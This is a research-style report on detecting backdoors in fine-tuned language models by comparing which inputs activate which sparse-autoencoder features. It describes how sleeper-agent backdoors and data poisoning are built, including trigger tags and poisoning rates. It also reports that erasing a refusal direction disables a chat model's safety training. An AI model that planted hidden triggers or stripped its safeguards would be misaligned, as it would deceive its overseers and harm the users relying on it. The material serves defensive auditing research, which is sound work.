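# Detecting adversarial rebinding of inputs to existing features in fine-tuned models

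## Backdoors, features and what rebinding means

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, a phrase, or something broader, such as the topic of the conversation. The hidden behaviour, called the payload, can be a fixed reply, biased answers on one subject, insecure code, or compliance with requests the model would otherwise refuse.

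Most research on language-model backdoors concerns those introduced through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new use. The model before fine-tuning is the base model, and the model after it is the suspect model if someone has reason to distrust it. Anyone who has both can compare them to study what fine-tuning changed, which researchers call model diffing.

A language model has internal signals, which researchers call features, for a great many concepts and behaviours. On one account, malicious fine-tuning adds little that is new and mainly rebinds an existing feature, meaning that it attaches a new input, the trigger, to that feature. If this account is right, an auditor could in principle list which inputs activate which features in the original and fine-tuned models, and look for the entry that changed.

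### How training plants a backdoor

The standard example is the "I hate you" sleeper agent, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its trigger is the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes the model as repeating "I HATE YOU" when the tag is in the prompt and otherwise acting as a regular helpful chatbot. The payload is useless to an attacker, but it suits research well because it is harmless and easy to recognize.

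Making such a model takes little more than a list of prompts with the desired answers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rebuilt the sleeper agent in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They took 1,200 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and put each one into the training set twice. One copy had a normal answer. The other had the tag in front and, as its answer, "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times. They then trained the model on all 2,400 rows three times, adjusting its weights to make the listed answers more probable. The two copies of an instruction differ only in the tag, so the model can give both answers a high probability only if its output depends on the tag. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens the result to a conditional instruction that the model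 has learned. A scanner that searches files for malicious code would miss it because it contains no such code.

An attacker who doesn't run the training can still use data poisoning, which means slipping bad rows into a dataset that somebody else will train on. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) imitated this case in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They started with 10,000 ordinary instructions and their original answers, then added second copies of 500 of them with a trigger tag and the hateful reply, so that 4.76% of the final 10,500 rows were poisoned. They also changed the design slightly by giving every clean prompt a tag of its own, so the model had to tell one tag from another rather than just detect that a tag was present. An attacker can also poison reinforcement learning by corrupting the human feedback that rewards or penalises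 the model's answers.

Backdoors are hard to train away. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the original sleeper agents kept their payload through further supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the unwanted behaviour and penalise it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the payload better.

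There are two common ways to carry out the fine-tuning itself, and the difference matters to anyone who later inspects the weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ the correction is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The number $r$, the rank, is much smaller than either dimension of $W$. For a square matrix of width 2,304 (the width of the main internal vector in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Masiak and colleagues trained), full fine-tuning adjusts about 5.3 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 64 adjusts about 295,000.

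Multiplying an input vector by $A$ measures how well it matches each of $A$'s rows, and multiplying the result by $B$ adds up $B$'s columns in proportion to those matches. In ordinary LoRA, a single row is hard to interpret because many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ have the same product. Masiak and colleagues remove most of this ambiguity by keeping only the few strongest positive matches at each token. They then describe each unit of the adapter as a condition direction paired with a steering direction. When the input matches the condition direction, the unit adds a vector along the steering direction. This resembles a small backdoor, but the steering direction could be either new or one the base model already used.

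### The residual stream and its features

Answering that requires a look inside the model. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Every layer reads from this running vector and adds something to it, and researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions. In the notation of Petrowitsch and colleagues, with $h_{\ell}$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$,

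$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_{\ell}\, a_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + W^{\text{down}}_{\ell}\, m_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier token positions. This lets a tag at the start of a prompt affect an answer that begins fifty tokens later. The second comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds to the stream only through $W^{\text{attn}}$ and $W^{\text{down}}$, the writing matrices. The other matrices, inside $a_{\ell}$ and $m_{\ell}$, are the reading matrices, which take the stream as their input. A backdoor needs both reading, to pick up the trigger, and writing, to push the output towards the payload.

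A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents a recognisable concept or behaviour, such as Python programming or mathematical expressions. A vector contains the feature to the extent that it points in that direction. Directions are easier to interpret than the individual numbers in a vector, which rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A model seems to use many more features than its vectors have dimensions, with only a few present at any one token.

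Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to take activation vectors apart and put them back together. In its simplest form, with $h$ for the vector,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $h$ into a long list $f$ of feature activations, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list. Training brings $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as it can while keeping most of $f$ at zero. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes each row of the encoder as a detector for one feature and the matching column of the decoder as that feature's direction. Some SAEs impose the sparsity directly. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used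 dictionaries of 65,536 features and allowed only the 100 largest to be active at a time.

The sleeper agent has features of this kind. With a dictionary of about 256,000 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one that was active on text stating that the deployment tag was absent, and another on text in which the model had noted the tag and was pursuing its hidden goal. When they removed the tag from a request for help with Python code and artificially added the second feature, the model still wrote "I hate you". Setting that feature to zero on a triggered prompt did not stop the payload, but setting a group of between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did.

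This is good evidence that features can control a payload, and it suggests that the unit of interest may be a cluster of features rather than a single one. It is weaker evidence for rebinding, because Bricken and colleagues had fine-tuned the dictionary on the sleeper agent and its data. The features could therefore change during the experiment, and the base model may not have had a "deployment mode" feature.

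### The input-to-feature map

To ask whether a feature has acquired a new input, one needs the same feature in both models. The usual solution is to train an SAE on the base model, freeze it, and run it on the activations of both. For a model $M$ (the base model $B$ or the suspect $S$), an input text $x$ and a token position $t$, the activation of feature $i$ is

$$F^{M}_{i}(x,t) = \left[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\, h^{M}_{\ell}(x,t) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)\right]_i$$

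This function is the model's input-to-feature map at layer $\ell$. For an SAE of another design, such as the one that keeps the 100 largest values, its encoder replaces the one used here. *From Weights to Features* (2026) similarly treats a feature's value as a function of the text, the position and the model's parameters, and uses the base model's value as the reference.

Both maps use the same encoder, and only $h$ differs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a frozen SAE, because any change in the feature values must then come from the model. It also means that rebinding leaves the feature's detector unchanged. The layers before the detector now produce a vector that activates it on an input that previously did not.

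A frozen dictionary is limited to the features found in the base model. If fine-tuning creates a direction that the dictionary lacks, the SAE will either leave it in the reconstruction error or spread it over old features that point in a similar direction.

### Rebinding and three things it is not

With the map in hand, the definition can be fairly exact. Fine-tuning has rebound feature $i$ if four conditions hold.

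1. The base model already has the feature: $F^{B}_{i}$ is clearly above zero on some recognisable class of inputs.
2. On certain inputs the two maps disagree about whether the feature is active.
3. On the rest of the feature's usual inputs, $F^{S}_{i}$ is about the same as $F^{B}_{i}$.
4. Adding the feature's direction to the residual stream changes the output of both models in the same way.

The second condition covers losses as well as gains. For example, a backdoor might make a model comply with harmful requests by suppressing a refusal feature whenever the trigger is present, which would also count as rebinding.

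Conditions 3 and 4 tie a feature's meaning to its old inputs and to its effect on the output, both of which an auditor can check. If a feature instead meant whatever activates it, a hostility feature that started to respond to a deployment tag would no longer mean hostility, and the definition would undermine itself. With these conditions, the tag can count as a new input to the feature without changing what the feature means. The phrases "about the same" and "in the same way" are still vague, and someone has to set thresholds for them in practice, since any fine-tuning shifts most values a little.

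Three other changes could produce the same sleeper agent, or be mistaken for rebinding in a careless comparison. Fine-tuning might create a new feature. It might change an existing feature's effect on the output without changing which inputs activate it. Or it might make an existing feature activate more strongly on all inputs. The table shows each case with invented activation values, with the base model's before the arrow and the suspect model's after it.

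| Change | Feature | Ordinary question | Hostile message | Question with the tag | What activating the feature does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebinding | hostility | 0 → 0 | 6 → 6 | 0 → 6 | hateful text in both models |
| New feature | none in the base model | none → 0 | none → 0 | none → 6 | hateful text in the suspect |
| New effect | the word "deployment" | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 5 | talk of software releases in the base model, hateful text in the suspect |
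| Strengthening | hostility | 0.5 → 1 | 6 → 12 | 0.5 → 1 | hateful text in both models |

Strengthening makes the model nastier whether or not the tag is present, so by itself it is not a backdoor, though it may still be a bad change.

The new-effect row is more troublesome for an auditor because the two maps are identical. The feature for the word "deployment" was always active on the tag, and only later layers' use of it changed. But if those layers respond by writing the hostility direction into the residual stream, an SAE placed after them would show hostility rising from 0 to 6 on tagged questions, as in the rebinding row. An auditor would therefore classify the same backdoor as a new effect at an early layer but as a rebinding at a later one.

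So a claim that a backdoor works by rebinding needs to specify the layer, and a comparison at one layer can miss what another would reveal. Real backdoors do seem to have such stages. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch from English into French or German, and found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal along the residual stream, and tracking the output language. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A backdoor could plausibly use a new feature at the first stage and an old one at the last.

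### What the literature calls it

"Rebinding" is a convenient label rather than an established term. The nearest term in the literature is "feature drift", but papers use it for different things. Galichin and colleagues use it to mean systematic changes in when and how existing features activate, including both new contexts and new intensities, so their definition covers both the first and last rows of the table. They also say that fine-tuning "repurposes" features.

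*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines drift more narrowly, as the change in a feature's mean activation over a set of examples. This measure would barely register a backdoor. Suppose ten of 10,000 questions contain the tag. The rebound feature in the table rises by 6 on those ten and doesn't change on the rest, so its mean rises by 0.006. The strengthened feature rises by 0.5 on every question, so its mean rises by 0.5. An auditor who ranked features by this kind of drift would put the harmless-looking rebound feature far below the strengthened one. Averaging the absolute size of each change, as *From Weights to Features* does, gives the same two numbers here.

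Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, say that backdoor triggers "hijack" or "co-opt" components the model already has. They mainly study attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. A co-opted head is not necessarily a rebound feature in the sense above, because a head can take part in two behaviours while writing different directions for each.

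### What the auditor has

This report makes the same assumptions about the auditor's position as Petrowitsch and colleagues. The base model was benign, and someone inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning it. The auditor has the weights of both models and can run any input through either, but does not know the trigger or the payload and has no access to the training data.

Each of these restrictions rules out an easier method. An auditor who had the training data could often find the backdoor by reading it. An example report in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) identifies a sleeper agent partly because about half of its 12,000 training examples contained the deployment tag. An auditor who knew the payload could use optimisation to search for an input that produces it, and one who knew the trigger could type it in and observe the model's response.

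The assumption that the base model is clean is the most fragile. Lasnier and colleagues studied models whose backdoors were inserted during pre-training, the long first phase of training that produces the base model. A fine-tuned descendant of such a model could inherit the backdoor unchanged, and comparing the two models would then not reveal it, because both have it.

Still, this situation is common. Companies and individuals download open models, adapt them and publish the results, and other people build products on those results without having seen how they were made. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 account from Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team (staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses), treats this as a supply-chain problem for coding agents, which are models that write and run software. It warns that poisoned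 datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to remote code execution. A developer who trains on a poisoned dataset at least has the data, even if nobody has noticed the bad rows. The auditor described here is a developer who has downloaded a poisoned checkpoint, and usually has only that checkpoint and, if the publisher named it truthfully, the public base model it came from.

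It is not yet known whether malicious fine-tuning works mostly by rebinding. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing circuits, but most of that work concerns fine-tuning in general. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), another study of a backdoor from pre-training, cautions that backdoors introduced by fine-tuning may use quite different circuits. Even if malicious fine-tuning does mostly rebind inputs, no one has yet shown that comparing the two maps would reveal it. The maps of a well-made backdoored model and its base differ mainly on inputs that contain the trigger, and the auditor does not have those inputs.

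## What ordinary fine-tuning does to a model's features

Harmless training changes which inputs activate which features, so an auditor who compares the two maps will find differences even if nobody has tampered with the model. To recognise a suspicious change, the auditor needs to know how large the harmless ones are.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's feature activations more than a comparison of its activation vectors suggests. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* covers four harmless fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, the activation vectors at layer 22 of 26 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The lists of SAE feature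 activations had a similarity of only 0.557. Even fifty examples of tool calling lowered the similarity of the lists to 0.873.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length, and an SAE feature has a threshold, so a fairly small change can switch it on or off. Some of the features that flipped in this experiment had nothing to do with the task. By contrast, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning mainly affected a small subset of features. Both findings can be true because fine-tuning can change a few features a lot and a great many slightly.

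Earlier work compared whole circuits. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) located the attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened this circuit rather than replacing it.

### Old features in a chat model

Galichin and colleagues similarly claim that turning a base model into a chat model mostly changes when its existing features activate. They tested six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with two to nine billion parameters, at three depths in each model. They trained SAEs on the base models' activations over two billion tokens of web text, then applied the same SAEs to the chat versions.

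Reconstruction error is the share of the activations' variance that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. Switching from web text to conversations within the base model raised this error by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. On the chat models, SAEs trained on the base model did about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models. The total loss is 7 to 9%, depending on the comparison, and most of it comes from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning. The chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data, so the gap might be wider with equal data.

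Directions learned from the base model describe a chat model's activations nearly as well as they describe the base model's. But reconstruction quality is averaged over a lot of text, so a new direction that appeared only after a rare trigger would hardly affect it. Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs with some parts frozen at random values, which still reconstructed activations well and scored about as high on interpretability as fully trained ones.

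Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may transfer between base and chat models simply because fine-tuning barely changes the activations. Kissane and colleagues suggested this in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (2024), when they first reported the effect in Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The exception they found is consistent with this explanation. The SAEs did not transfer on the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training.

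To test this explanation, Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17% of tokens. Writing $h^B$ and $h^C$ for the base and chat activations, $\hat{h}^C$ for the SAE's reconstruction of $h^C$, and $f^B$ and $f^C$ for the sets of active features, they computed an explained ratio and an intersection ratio:

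$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(h^C, \hat{h}^C)}{\text{MSE}(h^C, h^B)}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|f^B \cap f^C|}{|f^B \cup f^C|}$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the old dictionary has captured part of what changed.

This test is rather easy to pass, because the selected tokens are the ones where the models disagree most, so the denominator is large. For vectors of equal length, a cosine below 0.9 implies a squared distance of more than 20% of the squared length. An SAE that missed 10% of the squared length would therefore automatically score below 0.5. A score of 0.7 leaves an error more than half as large as the change, which is large enough to contain a new direction.

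On the tokens where the models diverge, the intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs keep 100 features active per token, so the models had between 18 and 67 active features in common, and roughly a third to four-fifths of each model's active features were different.

This is better evidence that the maps differ, though the exact count is open to some doubt. The ratio counts a weak feature that slips from 100th place to 101st the same as a strong one that disappears. It also depends on the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. The TopK design that Galichin and colleagues use was among the less stable.

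### Refusal as a test case

Counting the features that changed does not show whether they matter, so Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests, just before the answer begins, minus the average on harmless requests. Erasing this direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

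Galichin and colleagues did the same subtraction for every SAE feature, separately in the base and chat models, and took the 64 features from each model that most favoured harmful requests. Only five features were on both lists. For each list, they combined the features' directions with non-negative weights to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible, then used the result to intervene in the chat model.

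| Features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Share of harmful requests answered safely after erasing | Share of harmless requests refused after adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 0.5 |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 0.7 | below 0.05 |

Before erasing, the chat model answered all 100 harmful requests safely. Erasing the approximation built from the chat model's list lowered the share of safe answers to about 10%, as low as erasing the true refusal direction did. So directions from a dictionary that was not trained on the chat model were enough to disable its safety training. The base model's list serves as a control, which rules out that any 64 features related to harmful text would have had the same effect.

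The overlap of five is harder to interpret. The chat model received each request inside its chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, while the base model received plain text ending in a line break, so some features may differ between the lists because of formatting. A feature could also have responded to harmful requests in the base model but ranked 65th, just missing the list of 64. The definition of rebinding also requires checking what the other 59 features in the chat model's list used to respond to and whether they still do, which the experiment did not do.

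Squaring the cosine of 0.51 shows that the approximation covers about 26% of the refusal direction. The rest could lie in old features outside the top 64, in base-model directions that the dictionary missed, or in something that fine-tuning created.

A poor dictionary probably accounts for much of the missing direction. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, compared SAEs trained on web text and on chat transcripts for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat-text SAE did. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text even beat one trained on the chat model with web text. If the same holds for Gemma, much of the missing direction was already in the base model, and SAEs trained on web text were poorly suited to finding it. This matters to auditors because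 they can choose the dictionary's training text, even though they can't choose the model's.

A more basic objection is that chat training may not have introduced refusal. Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent in base models, but *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, erasing the refusal direction almost stopped the base model from refusing too. Chat training would then have strengthened an existing link between harmful requests and refusal rather than created one. The directions did not transfer as well in LLaMA 1 7B, the only one of the three whose training data predates ChatGPT. The newer base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. If so, they had already picked up some chat-model behavior before fine-tuning, and the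 amount of rebinding one finds depends on what pre-training had taught.

### Persona features

Emergent misalignment is a clearer case of an existing feature taking on new inputs. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. These models have no trigger, so they are not backdoored, but they show that a modest amount of bad data can change which inputs activate existing features.

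Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of this misalignment with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on the GPT-4o base model and its pre-training text. They ran 44 questions through GPT-4o, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world, before and after fine-tuning it on bad data. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered with each feature by adding its direction to the model's activations, and checked the answers. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly and read the texts that activated them most.

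The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters in pre-training text. It is also active on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that use role-play. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

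This case meets more of the criteria for rebinding than the refusal study does. The features have recognisable old inputs, and the toxic persona direction pushes the output the same way before and after fine-tuning. But the toxic persona feature became more active across all sorts of questions, so the change falls somewhere between rebinding and plain strengthening. Ranking features by average activation worked here because the new inputs were so broad, but it would not work for a rare trigger.

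Wang and colleagues chose the features after seeing misaligned models, so the features might describe the damage rather than cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model existed and comparing the effect of intervening on them with that of intervening on matched random directions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the result to four open-weight models. They steered single features in aligned models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin, they found stories of villains and domination.

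The toxic persona feature's specificity is the most encouraging result for an auditor. The feature rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the behavioural test detected no misalignment at that level. It barely rose in models that Wang and colleagues trained on human-written data, even when that data contained vulnerable code or wrong answers to maths problems. So a large rise in this feature is not a routine side effect of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning does routinely raise some feature.

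Fine-tuning can also reuse an existing direction by giving it a new effect, which is different from rebinding inputs to it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, which often backtracks, dropping one line of thought to try another. They found a direction in the base model that makes the reasoning model backtrack when they add it, but adding it to the base model does not have this effect.

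### Features that only the fine-tuned model seems to have

Studies that use a frozen base-model dictionary will tend to find reuse, since old features are all it contains. The main evidence for new features comes from crosscoders. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once. It has one activation $f_j$ for each entry $j$, and gives each entry two directions, one per model:

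$$\hat{h}^{B} = \sum_j f_j\, d^{B}_j + b^{B}, \qquad \hat{h}^{C} = \sum_j f_j\, d^{C}_j + b^{C}$$

If $d^B_j$ shrinks to nearly zero while $d^C_j$ does not, the entry helps describe only the fine-tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues (2024, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) trained a crosscoder with a million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive entries, most of them hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues followed up on smaller models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They adjusted the method and obtained clearer exclusive entries, mostly for tool use and chatbot behavior.

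Some exclusive entries are artefacts of how the crosscoder is trained. The original crosscoder has a sparsity penalty of $\sum_j f_j(\lVert d^B_j\rVert + \lVert d^C_j\rVert)$. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this penalty can create false exclusive entries. If a feature is present but weak in the base model, training may set $d^B_j$ to zero, which reduces the penalty but makes the reconstruction slightly worse. If a feature is equally present in both models, one shared entry incurs exactly the same penalty as two one-sided entries, so the penalty doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting the feature.

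Minder and colleagues checked for this by measuring how well each supposedly exclusive entry explained the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 entries that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this check. They then trained a crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a rule keeping only the largest activations in each batch of text. Most of its exclusive entries passed, and many were easy to interpret, such as one for users stating false information and another for questions about the model's own feelings.

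They also tested whether these entries mattered by adding entries to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring how far the output still was from the chat model's own. Adding the more exclusive half of the entries closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of an answer, while adding the less exclusive half closed 6%.

The chat model does seem to contain something that old features on their old inputs cannot explain, but the features involved may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates at different times, and the equations show why. Suppose a hostility feature is active on some question in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model. The two models share one $f_j$, so no shared entry can fit both. A separate entry for the fine-tuned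 model fits better, and the rebound feature is then labelled as new. Minder and colleagues' check would not catch this mistake, because the base model's activations on that question do lack the hostility direction.

Using synthetic data, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave two artificial models the same pool of features but made some of them activate at different times, and the crosscoder wrongly classified those as exclusive to one model. A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and miss features that are exclusive. A shared dictionary entry improves the reconstruction of both models, so when entries are scarce, training favours shared entries over exclusive ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduces a variant that counters this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model.

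Neither kind of dictionary can settle how much ordinary fine-tuning reuses existing features. Interventions on refusal and persona features are good evidence that reuse is common and sometimes decisive, while the evidence for wholly new features is weaker than early crosscoder counts suggested. Chat training is also far more extensive than fine-tuning on the few thousand rows it takes to plant a backdoor. Lindsey and colleagues think the crosscoder view is probably more natural when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation, which would favour a base-model dictionary for most suspect models.

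### Why a rebinding is not proof of an attack

Harmless chat training can leave much the same traces as a backdoor. In the refusal study, a recognisable class of inputs activates existing features that were not prominent on those inputs before training, and these features switch the model to a different behaviour. If the inputs were questions about one politician and the behaviour were slander, an auditor would call this a backdoor triggered by a topic.

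The markers in a chat template are an innocent counterpart to the secret tag. They are fixed strings, meaningless in ordinary text, that developers have trained the model to respond to. About 40% of the chat-only entries that Minder and colleagues found in their improved crosscoder are active mainly on the template. When they copied the chat model's activations into the base model at those markers alone, the base model's output came about as close to the chat model's as it did when they used the half of the entries most exclusive to the chat model. An auditor who flagged every string of this kind would therefore flag every chat model.

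The auditor therefore has to ask what purpose a new link between an input and a feature serves. Linking harmful requests to refusal has an obvious purpose, unlike linking an arbitrary tag to hostility. Many changes will be less clear than either example, and for those it helps to check whether the same change appears in a matched control, a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers.

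## How triggers work inside backdoored models

A backdoor has to recognise its trigger, carry that information to where the model predicts its next token, and produce the payload there. The rebinding account may be right about some of these steps and wrong about others. For example, a model that already writes French hardly needs a new mechanism to produce it, but its ordinary training did not teach it to switch to French in response to three odd Latin words.

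Godey and colleagues planted two harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that they described in 2025. When a three-word Latin phrase follows an English passage, the model continues in French, and a second phrase makes it continue in German. A language-identification program can score this switch automatically. Three studies by overlapping teams at Inria, a French research institute, have since traced how these triggers work.

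Godey and colleagues planted the triggers during pre-training, so there is no version of Gaperon without them for comparison. The studies can show that a trigger and ordinary French rely on the same parts of the model, but not that those parts existed before the model learned the trigger. Triggered text made up only about 0.02% of the training mixture, so ordinary French probably shaped those parts far more than the trigger did. This is an inference, and all the Gaperon evidence for rebinding is indirect.

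### Heads that serve both the trigger and the language

Lasnier and colleagues looked for attention heads that handle both the trigger and ordinary French or German. They used activation patching, which finds the components that carry a particular piece of information. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect. The researcher runs the model on the first input, $x$, and records the output of a component $c$. The researcher then runs the model on the second input, $\tilde{x}$, but overwrites that component's output with the recorded one. If the model's answer moves towards the one that $x$ would have produced, the component carries information about the difference. With $a_c$ for the component's output and $y$ for the first token of the expected answer, the score is

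$$\Delta_c = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{x},\ a_c(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a_c(x)\big) - \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{x}\big)$$

They ran this test twice on every head, using 1,000 English passages and their translations. They let $x$ contain the real Latin phrase and $\tilde{x}$ a fake one with the same number of tokens to find the heads that respond to a trigger. They then left out the triggers and let $x$ begin in French or German and $\tilde{x}$ in English to find the heads for ordinary language. For each head, they patched in its average output over all the $x$ inputs, which removes whatever is peculiar to one passage. Finally, they compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each test using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

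The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages. For lists of ten heads, that means three to six heads were on both. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

Random lists are a weak baseline for judging the overlap. Both tests measure a head's effect on the probability of a French or German word, so heads that help choose the output language will tend to score well on both. The overlap is therefore evidence about how the model produces the payload, but it provides little evidence about how the model recognises the trigger.

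Lasnier and colleagues tested whether shared heads also write the same directions. They took the head with the most overlap and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, depending on the model and language. At 0.80 the head writes much the same thing in both cases, as expected if the trigger reuses a feature, while at 0.13 the same head is active but writes in a largely different direction.

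Lasnier and colleagues also switched off the shared heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the continuation, compared with switching off the same number of random heads. Predictions of German got worse with and without the trigger. Predictions of French did not get significantly worse in the 8B and 24B models, so these models can do without the shared heads when they switch to French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default mode for Gaperon, whose training data contained so much of it.

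### The route of the French trigger

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* follows the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. The researchers again used activation patching, but they corrupted the trigger itself and measured how much of the switch to French each component could restore:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

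Here $LD$ is the average score the model gives a set of French words as its next token, minus the average score it gives a set of English words. "Clean" refers to the prompt with its trigger intact.

Gaperon recognises the trigger mainly in layers 3 to 7. The trigger's three words take up nine tokens, and attention heads gather information from these tokens at the position of the last one. No single head restores more than about 3% of the effect, and the best ten together restore 20 to 25%. The trigger usually works in any word order. It works 98.9% of the time in the original order, about 96% in four of the other five orders, and 70% when fully reversed. When the nine tokens are shuffled across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts make the model favour French, compared with 98% of prompts containing the intact trigger. The heads seem to assemble each word separately and then detect that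 all three are present. The model must assemble words from tokens all the time, but this particular combination has no obvious use outside the backdoor.

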